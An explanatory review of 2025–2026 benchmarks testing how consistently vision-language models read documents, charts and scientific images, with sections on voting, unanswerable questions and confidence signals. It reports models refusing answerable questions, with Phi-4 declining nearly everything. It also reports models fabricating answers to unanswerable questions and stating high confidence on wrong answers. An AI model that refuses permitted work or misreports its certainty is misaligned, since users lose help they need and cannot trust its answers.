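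To score a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 scores of its four questions. The result estimates the chance that 16 attempts, four at each question, are all correct. A model that answers correctly in 23 of its 24 attempts at a family has a single-try accuracy of 96% but a family score of only 0.33.

The table gives results for nine of the models, in percent, at the highest reasoning setting tested. The last column covers the 51 vision families, which involve counting, colors, arrows, charts and text in images.

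| Model | One try | At least one right in four | All four right | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
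| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 91.9 | 81.7 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 | 21.3 |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on one try but average 85.8% when all 16 attempts must be right. The stricter rule also widens the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on all 16. Refusals count as failures and explain a little of this gap. Opus refused 1.6% of the time, and without those refusals its score on all 16 would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

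Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 90.2 and Claude Fable 5.2's 62.4 on the vision families, even though there are only 51 families. The 95% confidence intervals run from 82 to 98 for Astra and from 49 to 75 for Fable. Differences between neighboring models in the table are much less certain.

Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with text than with images. Across the 18 models, the highest reasoning setting raised the all-16 score by an average of 28.5 points over the low setting on questions about following strict instructions. The gain was 5.7 points for reading text in images, 5.0 for charts and 1.9 for counting objects. For a few models, the vision score fell. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 62.1 on the vision families at the low setting and 47.9 at the highest, where it used about 23 times as many reasoning tokens. Part of that drop may be chance, but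 these results give little reason to pay for more reasoning on visual questions. Extra reasoning probably helps less with images partly because most models encode the image only once, before they start reasoning.

### What the easy questions can show

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if five older models, attempting it four times each, gave at least one wrong answer between them. They filtered the variants in a similar way with seven models. Because this selected questions that models had failed, error rates on everyday questions should be lower.

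The filter can let through questions that models usually get right. If each of the five models failed a question only 5% of the time, there would be a 64% chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final test also came out after the questions were finished, so the filter did not select for their particular weaknesses.

A more serious limit for anyone interested in documents is that only seven families are about charts and 11 about text in images. A single chart family can therefore move a model's chart score by up to 14 points. The average gain of 5.0 points from extra reasoning is equivalent to about six more perfect scores among 126 combinations of model and chart family. The test material also doesn't closely resemble an annual report, because the charts are simple, the text questions favor handwriting and distorted lettering, and Gemini generated most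 of the pictures.

The benchmark shows that models make mistakes on easy questions, but not that people would be more consistent, because nobody attempted the variants or repeated a question. Four people attempted each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the families in which at least three succeeded. People were right 90.8% of the time on the remaining questions, which is lower than the best models' single-try accuracy. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

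### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Repeated runs of the same question can distinguish errors that vary from errors that persist. A model may read a blurred digit as a 3 on one run and an 8 on the next, while a model that takes its figure from the wrong column may repeat that mistake every time. Both kinds of error lower single-try accuracy, but they call for different remedies.

The results of Humanity's First Exam show that the models' errors are concentrated on a few questions, which they tend to get wrong repeatedly. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.2% chance of error on every attempt, regardless of the question, it would answer about 70% of questions correctly 16 times in a row. It actually did so on 92.4%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the same calculation gives 49%, compared with an actual 80.5%.

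The published scores also give the chance that a question keeps failing. If one attempt has failed, the chance that three more attempts at the same question all fail is:

(1 − pass@4) ÷ (1 − pass@1)

When Gemini 4 Carbon gets a question from this benchmark wrong, asking three more times produces no right answer in about 68% of cases (3.0 ÷ 4.4). The figure is 71% for Claude Fable 5.2, 58% for GPT-6 Luna and more than 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes few errors.

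Kelly and colleagues instead divide the errors by how much each kind lowers the all-16 score. On average, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Occasional failures count for more in this score than in single-try accuracy because one wrong attempt makes the whole family count as failed.

Failing one question is much weaker evidence that the model will fail a similar one. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's all-16 score would be 77.4%, only slightly below its actual 80.5%. In most families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed on just one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Correct answers on three similar pages are therefore weaker evidence about the fourth than they seem, so an answer on a chart redrawn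 with new data, for example, needs its own test.

Different models often fail on the same question, too. In one family of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Across all 18 models, 78 of 108 attempts at that question were wrong, compared with 11 wrong attempts at the other three combined. Something about that picture was hard for almost all of the models, even though it had passed a manual check for ambiguity.

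Many of the errors are also hard to notice, because an answer of 11 items looks as plausible as the correct answer of 12. An AI judge labeled 40% of the failures as off by one or wrong in a single element, while a second judge labeled 32% that way.

### When voting helps

A common way to make answers more reliable is to ask the question several times and take the most frequent answer. This works well when errors vary from run to run. If a model is right 80% of the time on a question, the chance that at least two of three runs are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. With five runs, the chance of at least three right answers rises to 94%.

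Voting can't correct an error that the model makes on every run, and it can lower accuracy when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the model is right on 40% of its runs and gives the same wrong answer on the other 60%, a majority vote among three runs is right only 35% of the time. The user doesn't know whether the most common answer is the right one.

The table compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. The first makes the same errors every time, and the second is equally likely to fail on any attempt.

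| | Same questions fail every time | Any question may fail |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 90% | 90% |
| At least one right in three | 90% | 99.9% |
| All three right | 90% | 73% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 97% |

The first model looks more reliable because it has the higher all-correct rate, but voting doesn't improve its accuracy. With voting over three runs, the second model is much more accurate than the first.

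Real models make both kinds of error. A vote among four runs can't choose an answer that none of them produced, so its accuracy can't exceed pass@4, the share of questions that at least one of the four runs answers correctly. On Humanity's First Exam, voting could therefore add at most 1.4 points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 0.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra, at four times the cost. GPT-6 Luna could gain up to 10.6 points, but it would still be less accurate than a single run of GPT-6 Astra.

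Repeated runs are useful for deciding which answers to check. If two runs give different figures, at least one is wrong, and a person can look at the page. If the runs agree, the answer may still be wrong. Turning off the randomness, as Gabburo and colleagues did for the open-weight models in MDU, doesn't help either, because a model then repeats its mistakes.

Asking a second model catches some errors that rerunning the first would miss, provided the two models fail on different questions. They may not, as the family that 15 of 18 models failed shows. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a question about protein levels under eight conditions. Four of ten models ranked two of the conditions as equal, although one measured 5% higher. A vote among all ten could easily have settled on the tie.

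### Thirty runs on documents

VLMBench's *How well do frontier models read documents?* (2026) applies repeated runs to material closer to office work, with 550 questions about leases, financial statements, congressional records and scientific diagrams. The plan is for five models to answer each question 30 times from the same page images and prompt.

VLMBench classifies each answer as an exact match with the reference, different only in presentation, or materially wrong, and accepts the first two. A spelled-out number or a missing unit counts as a difference in presentation, while a wrong magnitude is a material error. This distinction could be hard to apply to a financial statement in thousands of dollars, where leaving out the unit makes an amount look a thousand times smaller.

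Thirty runs of a question uncover occasional failures that six could easily miss. A model that is right only 61% of the time on a question has a 5% chance of getting six out of six right. To have the same chance of getting 30 out of 30 right, it would need to be right about 90% of the time. Even a perfect record on 30 runs doesn't rule out a failure rate of several percent.

VLMBench also compares a model's agreement between runs with its accuracy. It uses the term "danger zone" for high agreement and low accuracy, where a model reliably gives the same wrong answer. Voting can't fix this kind of error, and a user who relies on agreement between runs would accept the wrong answer.

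The rankings deserve little weight, however. The site's makers do not give their names or say who wrote the reference answers, so readers can't judge whether the makers had an interest in the result or the skill to check it. The headline figure of 82,500 graded answers is also too high. Five models with 550 questions and 30 runs each would produce that number, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had completed only five of its 30 runs, so the total is at most 68,750. VLMBench is a well-designed test of document reading, but it needs to be run by people who identify themselves and publish their method.

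### Scientific images and tools

Repeating the question does little about errors that the model repeats, so changing how the model examines the image is more promising. VIALS tests this approach on images from life-science laboratories, such as gels, microscope pictures and plots of cell measurements. Thirty-one contributors, most with doctoral-level training, wrote and reviewed its 161 tasks. A second expert, and often a third, answered each task without seeing the first expert's answer.

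Lau and colleagues at Handshake AI ran each model three times. Without tools, the two best models in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each had a single-try accuracy of 26.5%. Repeating a question sometimes produced a correct answer after a failure, but no model solved more than about 40% of the tasks even once in three attempts, and none solved as many as 17% on all three.

The results changed greatly when the same models could write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images.

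| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4 | 65.8 | 139 times as many |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9 | 64.2 | 28 times as many |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5 | 60.7 | 432 times as many |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 40.4 | 11 times as many |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8 | 7.0 | 10 times as many |

These accuracies are for a single try, and all five models used the same software to run the tools. Kimi K3 gained more than 43 points with tools, far more than the difference between one try and the best of three in the test without them. GLM-4.6V did slightly worse with tools, so they only help a model that can use them. Better software also matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% in OpenAI's own coding program.

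*VIALS-AA* (2026), by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, shows how consistent newer models are with tools. In November 2026 the company ran each of the 161 tasks three times and counted a task only if all three answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 103 tasks (64%) and GPT-6 Astra was next with 101, a gap too small to establish which model is better.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three quarters of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, so their pass@3 scores are about equal. But Astra got all three attempts right on 63% of the tasks, compared with only 45% for Kimi. Kimi was therefore right on some attempts and wrong on others for about 30% of the tasks, compared with roughly 12% for Astra. Voting across runs could help Kimi more than Astra for this reason, though three runs may not be enough to gain much from it.

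More inspection did not always produce better answers. One task asks for the molecular weight of a faint spot on a gel, which means comparing the spot's height with a scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and gave the correct answer, 40 to 50 kilodaltons, in six steps. Grok 4.7 took 27 steps and looked at 20 views of the image, but answered 50 to 70 kilodaltons. It had apparently measured the printed label next to the spot instead of the spot. All its grids and reference lines repeated that mistake, so checking within a run can fail for the same reason that voting does.

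Reading a spot's height against a scale is much like reading an unlabeled bar against an axis, where measuring tools also helped GPT-4o. The rest of VIALS is less like ordinary documents. Experts needed 16 minutes on average to answer a task and justify their answer, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 64% score on VIALS doesn't mean it would fail on a third of invoices.

### Many fields on one form

Even a small error rate matters when one document requires many answers. If a model reads each field correctly with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, it gets all m fields right with probability p^m. At 95% accuracy per field, it gets every field right on a 20-field form only 36% of the time. At 99%, it does so 82% of the time.

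| Accuracy per field | 5 fields | 20 fields | 50 fields | 100 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

To get 95% of 20-field forms completely right, a model would need about 99.74% accuracy per field, or one error in every 390 fields. At 99% accuracy per field, a batch of 1,000 such forms would contain about 200 wrong fields, spread over roughly 180 forms.

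The assumption of independence matters a great deal. At 95% accuracy, a 20-field form has one error on average, but the share of forms with no errors could range from 0%, if every form had exactly one error, to 95%, if all the errors came from the 5% of forms with unreadable scans. The four questions in each family of Humanity's First Exam failed almost independently, which suggests that the formula is a reasonable starting point. But those questions came with separate pictures or texts, while the fields on a form share the same scan, so errors in the fields are more likely to occur together.

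Majority voting across runs can greatly increase the share of forms read without any errors, but only if the errors vary between runs. Suppose a model reads 95% of fields correctly in a single run, which gets 36% of 20-field forms entirely right. The user then runs each form three times and accepts the majority answer for each field. If every field has the same 5% chance of an error on each run, accuracy per field rises to 99.3%, and 86% of forms are entirely right. If the same 5% of fields fail every time, the share of correct forms stays at 36%. If half of the errors vary and half repeat, it rises to 58%.

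Repeated errors can be easier to fix once someone finds them. If a model always enters the subtotal where the total belongs, it will make the same mistake on every invoice with that layout, and a clearer instruction may correct them all. Comparing the line items with the total would reveal the mistake on the first invoice, but running the invoice again would only produce the same subtotal.

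## Questions without an answer, and how sure models say they are

An invoice may not show the delivery date that a user asks for. A model can say that the date is missing, so the user knows to look elsewhere, or it can give another date from the page, such as the date of issue. The wrong date looks like any correct answer, so the user has no reason to check it, and it may end up in a payment schedule.

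Answering is worth the risk only if:

chance of error × cost of a wrong answer < cost of declining

Suppose a person needs five minutes to look up something the model declines to answer, but two hours to trace and correct a wrong figure in a finished report. The model should then answer only if its chance of error is below 5 ÷ 120, or about 4%. To follow this rule, it has to recognize unanswerable questions and estimate how likely its other answers are to be right.

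### Questions with a detail changed

*Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro, 2026) tests how well models recognize unanswerable questions. Its benchmark, VRD-UQA, starts from 595 answerable questions about multi-page documents from the DUDE and MP-DocVQA collections. Software finds the names, dates, places and similar terms in each question and replaces one to three of them with terms of the same type from elsewhere in the document. A language model then smooths the wording.

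One original question asks about the holidays in 2009 when most people were killed while driving. The altered version asks which timeframe in 2011 had the most people killed while driving. It sounds reasonable because the document mentions 2011, but the document doesn't contain the answer. Other swaps change a reference to the document's structure, such as "Figure" to "Table". The replacement terms come from titles, tables, footnotes and other parts of the same page or a different one.

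The swaps produced 2,176 questions, many of which still had an answer by accident, so Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each question against every page and judged 593 unanswerable. Human reviewers agreed with these judgments about 97% of the time. But the check also removed any unanswerable question that Gemini wrongly judged answerable, so the remaining ones may be easier to recognize as unanswerable than those a user would ask by mistake.

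The models processed each document one or a few pages at a time, and the only correct response was "No answer". The page score is the average share of correct responses. The document score counts a question as correct only if the model declined to answer it every time.

| Model | DUDE, document | DUDE, page | MP-DocVQA, document | MP-DocVQA, page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.9 | 75.4 | 58.1 | 84.2 |
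| Gemma 3 27B | 50.3 | 78.6 | 39.4 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 | 83.5 | 49.0 | 88.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 40.1 | 71.7 | 35.7 | 70.8 |
| InternVL3-78B | 32.6 | 78.1 | 21.9 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 28.9 | 68.0 | 32.5 | 79.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | 26.7 | 71.3 | 24.1 | 78.2 |
| Ovis1.6 9B | 24.1 | 67.4 | 21.7 | 79.2 |
| Molmo 7B | 23.0 | 55.4 | 34.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.4 | 63.8 | 26.4 | 77.5 |
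| Phi-4 Multimodal | 7.0 | 24.8 | 3.7 | 21.1 |

The table leaves out the twelfth model, OpenAI's o3, because its published scores look wrong. All eight of its DUDE scores are exactly 2.5 points higher than GPT-4.1 mini's. One of them is 9.2% on a group of only 15 questions, according to the supplement to the November 2025 preprint. One correct response out of 15 would give 6.7% and two would give 13.3%, so 9.2% is impossible.

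Even the best model invented an answer somewhere in the document for about 40% of questions. Model size explains little, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3. On DUDE, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a lower page score than InternVL3-78B but nearly twice its document score, so its mistakes were concentrated in fewer questions. The document score is harsh for all the models, because someone who uploads a whole document gets only one answer. But sending more pages at a time doesn't solve the problem, since accuracy fell as the number of pages grew.

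The models did best on questions where a place or number had been changed, and worst where a reference to the document's structure had been changed. They made mistakes more often when the replacement term came from the same page than when it came from another page. The next table shows page scores by the part of the page involved, averaged over the 11 models above.

| Part of the page | DUDE | MP-DocVQA |
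|---|---|---|
| Headers, footers and notes | 63 | 75 |
| Running text | 60 | 67 |
| Figures | 57 | 56 |
| Titles | 56 | 44 |
| Tables | 52 | 52 |

Position on the page mattered mostly in MP-DocVQA, where the average was 51% for the top left quarter and 73% for the bottom right. Napolitano and colleagues link this difference to the titles and tables that are often in the top left.

Telling the models that a question might have no answer, which users can easily do, raised their scores significantly, and adding OCR text raised them further. But every question in VRD-UQA is unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a better score comes from better judgment or from declining more often.

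### Models that decline too often

*Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests answerable and unanswerable questions together. Its benchmark, MISS-QA, has 1,500 questions about diagrams in 465 AI papers, and 26.5% of the questions have no answer in the paper. Researchers wrote questions after reading only the abstract, the introduction and the diagram, then read the whole paper to see whether it answered them.

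The results table is easy to misread. It has five columns for types of question, followed by one for unanswerable questions, which looks like a sixth type. But the first five columns already add up to the 1,000 questions in the test set, so the 225 unanswerable ones are spread among them. Accuracy on the other 775 is therefore:

(1,000 × overall accuracy − 225 × accuracy on unanswerable questions) ÷ 775

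| Model | Overall | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 78.3 | 33.8 | 91 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8 | 60.0 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3 | 88.0 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 34.7 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.6 | 33.3 | 70 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 32.4 | 93.3 | 15 |

Of the 18 models in the study, Phi-4 scores highest on unanswerable questions but gets only 15% of the answerable ones right, probably because it declines nearly everything. In VRD-UQA, it gave the correct "No answer" only 21% to 25% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, so how often it declines seems to depend more on the test than on whether the question has an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a milder version of the same pattern. Two doctoral students scored 85% on unanswerable questions and 89% overall, so people can do well on both kinds, although they answered only 50 questions.

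Which model is best depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Based on the scores above, o4-mini would have the highest overall accuracy if fewer than about 24% of questions had no answer, GPT-4.1 between 24% and 44%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash above that. These thresholds assume that a wrong answer and a needless refusal are equally bad. If wrong answers are worse, the more cautious models become the better choice at lower percentages.

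One remedy is to score questions in pairs. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of ways to make models decline to answer, reports "dual accuracy", which gives credit only if a model answers a solvable question correctly and declines its unsolvable counterpart. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

### Missing evidence in long reports

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) changed the documents as well as the questions. They took questions from MMLongBench-Doc and made some unanswerable by hiding the relevant page or passage, altering numbers or table columns, adding a contradictory caption, or asking about a period the document doesn't cover. The resulting test has 837 answerable and 689 unanswerable questions.

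They tried an ordinary prompt, a prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers, and the ordinary prompt with a second copy of the model that checked each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". Each cell below gives the percentage of answerable questions the model got right, then the percentage of unanswerable ones it declined.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With a warning | With a checker |
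|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3 / 17.0 | 64.6 / 71.2 | 46.2 / 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 / 2.0 | 61.2 / 53.5 | 55.8 / 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 58.2 / 3.6 | 59.8 / 37.9 | 45.0 / 64.4 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models answered at least 83% of the questions that had no answer. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 54 points more of the unanswerable questions and lost fewer than three points on the answerable ones. The checker was a worse trade-off for Claude because it lowered its score on answerable questions by 21 points. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may need less prompting, but a warning does so little harm that it is still worth including.

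With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined 86.4% of the questions whose evidence was missing but only 37.6% of those with contradictory evidence. The second figure may understate the model's performance, since trusting a table over a caption that disagrees with it can be sensible. Still, a user would want to know about the conflict.

### Answering only when confident

A model can also have low confidence in its answer when the question has one, perhaps because the print is faint. In selective answering, the system gives each answer a confidence score, returns only those above a threshold, and leaves the rest to a person.

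Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 820 right. It has at least 95% confidence in 400 of its answers, and 8 of those are wrong. Another 300 answers have a confidence of 80% to 95%, with 27 wrong. The next 200 are between 50% and 80%, with 65 wrong, and the last 100 are below 50%, with 80 wrong. The table shows what happens as the confidence threshold rises, and compares this model with one that is just as accurate but whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

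| Threshold | Share answered | Error rate, informative confidence | Error rate, uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 90% | 11% | 18% |
| 80% | 70% | 5% | 18% |
| 95% | 40% | 2% | 18% |

If the model's confidence is informative, a user who can accept 5% errors can let it answer 70% of the questions. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of selective answering, calls this share the coverage at a given risk. A person has to handle the remaining questions, including 155 that the model would have got right. If the model's confidence is uninformative, raising the confidence threshold only leaves more questions for the person, and no threshold brings the error rate down to 5%.

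Good calibration isn't enough to make a threshold useful. The second model is right 82% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 82% confidence on every answer, but no threshold could then separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that reported 99% for every right answer and 97% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 98% would separate them perfectly.

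*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), which gave models tables as text, found that GPT-4o's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were right. It averaged 99.5% for both right and wrong answers. Given one of each, it would rank the right answer higher only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A better method was to ask the same question with the table in several formats and measure how often the answers agreed. This reduced calibration error by 45% to 63% across five models.

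Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, usually measured by sorting answers into bands of similar confidence:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

*VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese questions with images, found an error of 48.2 points for GPT-4.1, 33.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.7 for o3, the only one it classes as a reasoning model. The lower error for o3 suggests that reasoning helps but doesn't settle the matter, because the three models differ in much more than reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), however, reports that written reasoning makes vision-language models overconfident.

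### Which confidence signal to use

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compared several sources of confidence on questions about text in images. Token probability is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote:

confidence = exp(average of log pᵢ)

To measure stated confidence, Yao and colleagues had the model rate its answer from 1 to 5. To measure agreement, they had it answer five more times and averaged how closely the characters in those answers matched the original. They also trained a model to judge answers, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict errors from the model's internal activity. They set the thresholds on separate validation questions.

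The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OCRBench v2, a broad test of reading, and on questions about charts, maps and web pages. The share of questions the model answered was calculated from the published scores.

| Method | OCRBench v2: answered | Of those, right | Charts, maps, web pages: answered | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to say "I don't know" if unsure | 100% | 42% | about 100% | 53% |
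| Stated confidence | 29% | 56% | 27% | 78% |
| Token probability | 23% | 73% | 56% | 65% |
| Agreement between samples | 16% | 87% | 44% | 66% |
| Trained judge | 41% | 76% | 65% | 74% |
| Probes | 41% | 78% | 62% | 78% |

Inviting this small model to admit uncertainty had almost no effect. Agreement gave the most accurate answers on OCRBench v2, but only by withholding five out of six answers. The probes let the model answer far more questions with good accuracy, but they need access to the model's internals, which isn't available for closed models.

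Probes also need training examples similar to the user's material. When trained on the charts, maps and web pages, probes correctly decided whether to answer only 54% of the time on three other datasets, compared with 68% for agreement. Anyone without a few hundred checked answers from their own material would do better with agreement.

Larger models may state their confidence more usefully. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about long documents. Declining to answer when the model stated low confidence caught 76.6% of the unanswerable questions, while 60.0% of the answerable ones were still answered correctly. Declining when no answer had a majority among ten samples did worse, at 69.2% and 41.4%. The comparison is biased toward stated confidence, because the researchers chose its threshold using the test questions themselves. The sampling method may also have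 counted differently worded versions of the same answer as disagreement.

The same model's stated confidence identified only 5.5% of the unanswerable exam questions with images. A confidence threshold that works for one type of task therefore needs to be tested again on another. Some small models can't report confidence reliably. In a pilot for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the best of three prompts got a usable confidence number from SmolVLM on one question out of five.

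### Pointing to the evidence

A model can also mark the part of the page that supports its answer, so that a person can check it quickly. *DocAttriBench* (2026) asks models to draw a box around the relevant paragraph, table or figure, and *CiteVQA* (2026) grades the cited region separately from the answer. Separate grades are useful because the answer can be wrong when the cited region is right, and vice versa. In VELD-QA, the Gemini 2.5 models often cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. A box around a whole table also wouldn't show that the model had used the wrong row.

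Models also leave out much of the evidence. *ViDoRe V3* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemini 3 Pro to box their evidence on pages that people had already marked up. It reports that model and human both marked 16% to 17% of pages, and that only the human marked 26% to 27%. The paper describes both figures as shares of the human-marked pages, but then they should add up to 100%. They are more likely shares of all pages, which would mean that the models marked about four in ten of the pages people did. A missing box is therefore weak evidence that a page is irrelevant.

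### Hedging in wrong answers

Most users never see a confidence score, so they have to judge how sure a model is from the wording of its answer. Kelly and colleagues studied this wording in Humanity's First Exam, their benchmark of easy questions. For each question that a model had failed, an AI judge read one wrong response and noted whether it expressed doubt or offered alternatives. Anthropic's models did so in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The judge was an Anthropic model, but a Google model used as a second judge ranked the companies in the same order, at 26%, 10% and 6%. Models declined to give any definite answer in only 4% of wrong responses.

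These figures don't show that hedging is a useful warning, because Kelly and colleagues did not label hedging in the correct answers. Suppose a model is right 93% of the time and hedges on 39% of its wrong answers. If it hedges on only 5% of its right answers, about 37% of its hedged answers are wrong, so they are all worth checking. If it also hedges on 39% of its right answers, only 7% of its hedged answers are wrong, the same as for all its answers, so hedging doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

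## Tests on financial, medical and other working documents

Several studies from 2026 test VLMs on the kinds of documents that offices have to process, including faded registers and forms with notes squeezed into the margins. A few measure how much time staff save by working from a model's draft.

### Investment documents

*When Tables Go Crazy* (Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on French fund prospectuses and similar documents. Its benchmark, SCRIBE FINANCE (also called Multimodal Finance Eval), has 1,204 questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 drafted the questions, and an expert in financial data checked every draft, rewriting or removing three quarters of them. The tested models received only the relevant excerpt, so they did not have to search a whole prospectus, which can exceed 600 pages. Three judge models voted on each answer.

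| Model | Text | Tables | Charts | Dialogue, correct earlier answers | Dialogue, own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.8 | 85.8 | 61.7 | 86.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.4 | 80.0 | 45.3 | 73.8 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.0 | 85.0 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.0 | 85.8 | 46.1 | 70.8 | 50.8 |
| Pixtral Large (124B) | 87.8 | 71.7 | 46.1 | 70.8 | 46.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 88.4 | 51.7 | 34.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |

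The models received the text excerpts as text, so those scores do not measure reading from images. The table scores also overstate the models' ability. Almost half of the table questions are yes-or-no or true-or-false, so guessing would get about half of those right, and many of the others ask for a single value. On the harder questions in VELD-QA, nine models averaged only 28.9% on tables from financial reports.

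Charts were much harder than the older public tests would suggest. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 89.6 on ChartQA, according to Alibaba, but 45.3 on these charts.

In the dialogues, each question can build on earlier answers, so one mistake can make later answers wrong. One dialogue begins by asking for the maximum entry fee on €25,000 invested in a fund's class A shares, then asks whether the fee would differ for other classes. Suppose the fee is 2% for class A and 1% for class I, but the model misreads the class A fee as 5% and answers €1,250 instead of €500. When the user asks how much class I would save, the model correctly calculates that fee as €250 but answers €1,000 instead of €250, because it subtracts the fee from its earlier wrong answer.

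To measure this effect, Mouilleron and colleagues ran the dialogues twice, once with the correct earlier answers in the conversation and once with the model's own. All six models did worse with their own answers, by 11 to 28 points. The researchers conclude that larger models are no better protected. If one mistake spoiled every later answer, average accuracy over m turns would be:

(g + g² + … + g^m) ÷ m

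Here g is the accuracy when earlier answers are correct. For a seven-turn dialogue, the formula gives 58% for Qwen3-VL-32B, almost exactly its actual score. But it gives 23% for Pixtral 12B, which scored 52.3%, so Pixtral must often have recovered from earlier errors or guessed the right multiple-choice option.

The dialogue scores are weak evidence for any general limit near 50%, because they rest on only 65 questions and the models had to do calculations without writing out their working. The gain from correct earlier answers is still large enough to make it worth checking the first figure before asking a follow-up question, and putting the correct figure into the new question if the model got it wrong.

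### Finished pieces of work

Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes a benchmark built by Google DeepMind to test office work that involves many such steps and ends in a report or spreadsheet. Its 200 tasks come from ten industries and use architectural drawings, engineering schematics, clinical scans and other visually complex files. The model works as an agent, with up to 250 turns to run code, search the web and inspect images before submitting a finished product, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a marked-up drawing.

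Experts wrote about 70 weighted criteria for each task. Some are basic checks that models should pass, and the rest are harder ones meant to separate strong models. The main score uses only the harder criteria:

score = weight of the harder criteria met ÷ weight of all the harder criteria

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57%, Gemini 4 Carbon 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%.

To estimate the cost of new flooring from a set of drawings, an agent would have to find the current floor plan, read its scale, measure the rooms, apply the prices and build a spreadsheet that the client can follow. A question-answering test might check the area of one room, while a test of the finished spreadsheet also checks whether the agent included every room and used the right prices. If the agent misreads the scale, every area and cost will be wrong, although the layout and formulas may still earn credit.

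The share of products that were ready to use could be much lower than the 57% score, because a single serious error can make a spreadsheet useless. The share of all criteria met is probably higher than 57%, since the main score leaves out the easier ones. Artificial Analysis gives no human score for comparison.

The grades may also be unreliable. GPT-6 Luna grades the finished files, and it correctly answered only 74.8% of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam on a single try. Grading against a list of criteria is easier than doing the task, but Luna could still miss a misplaced mark on a drawing.

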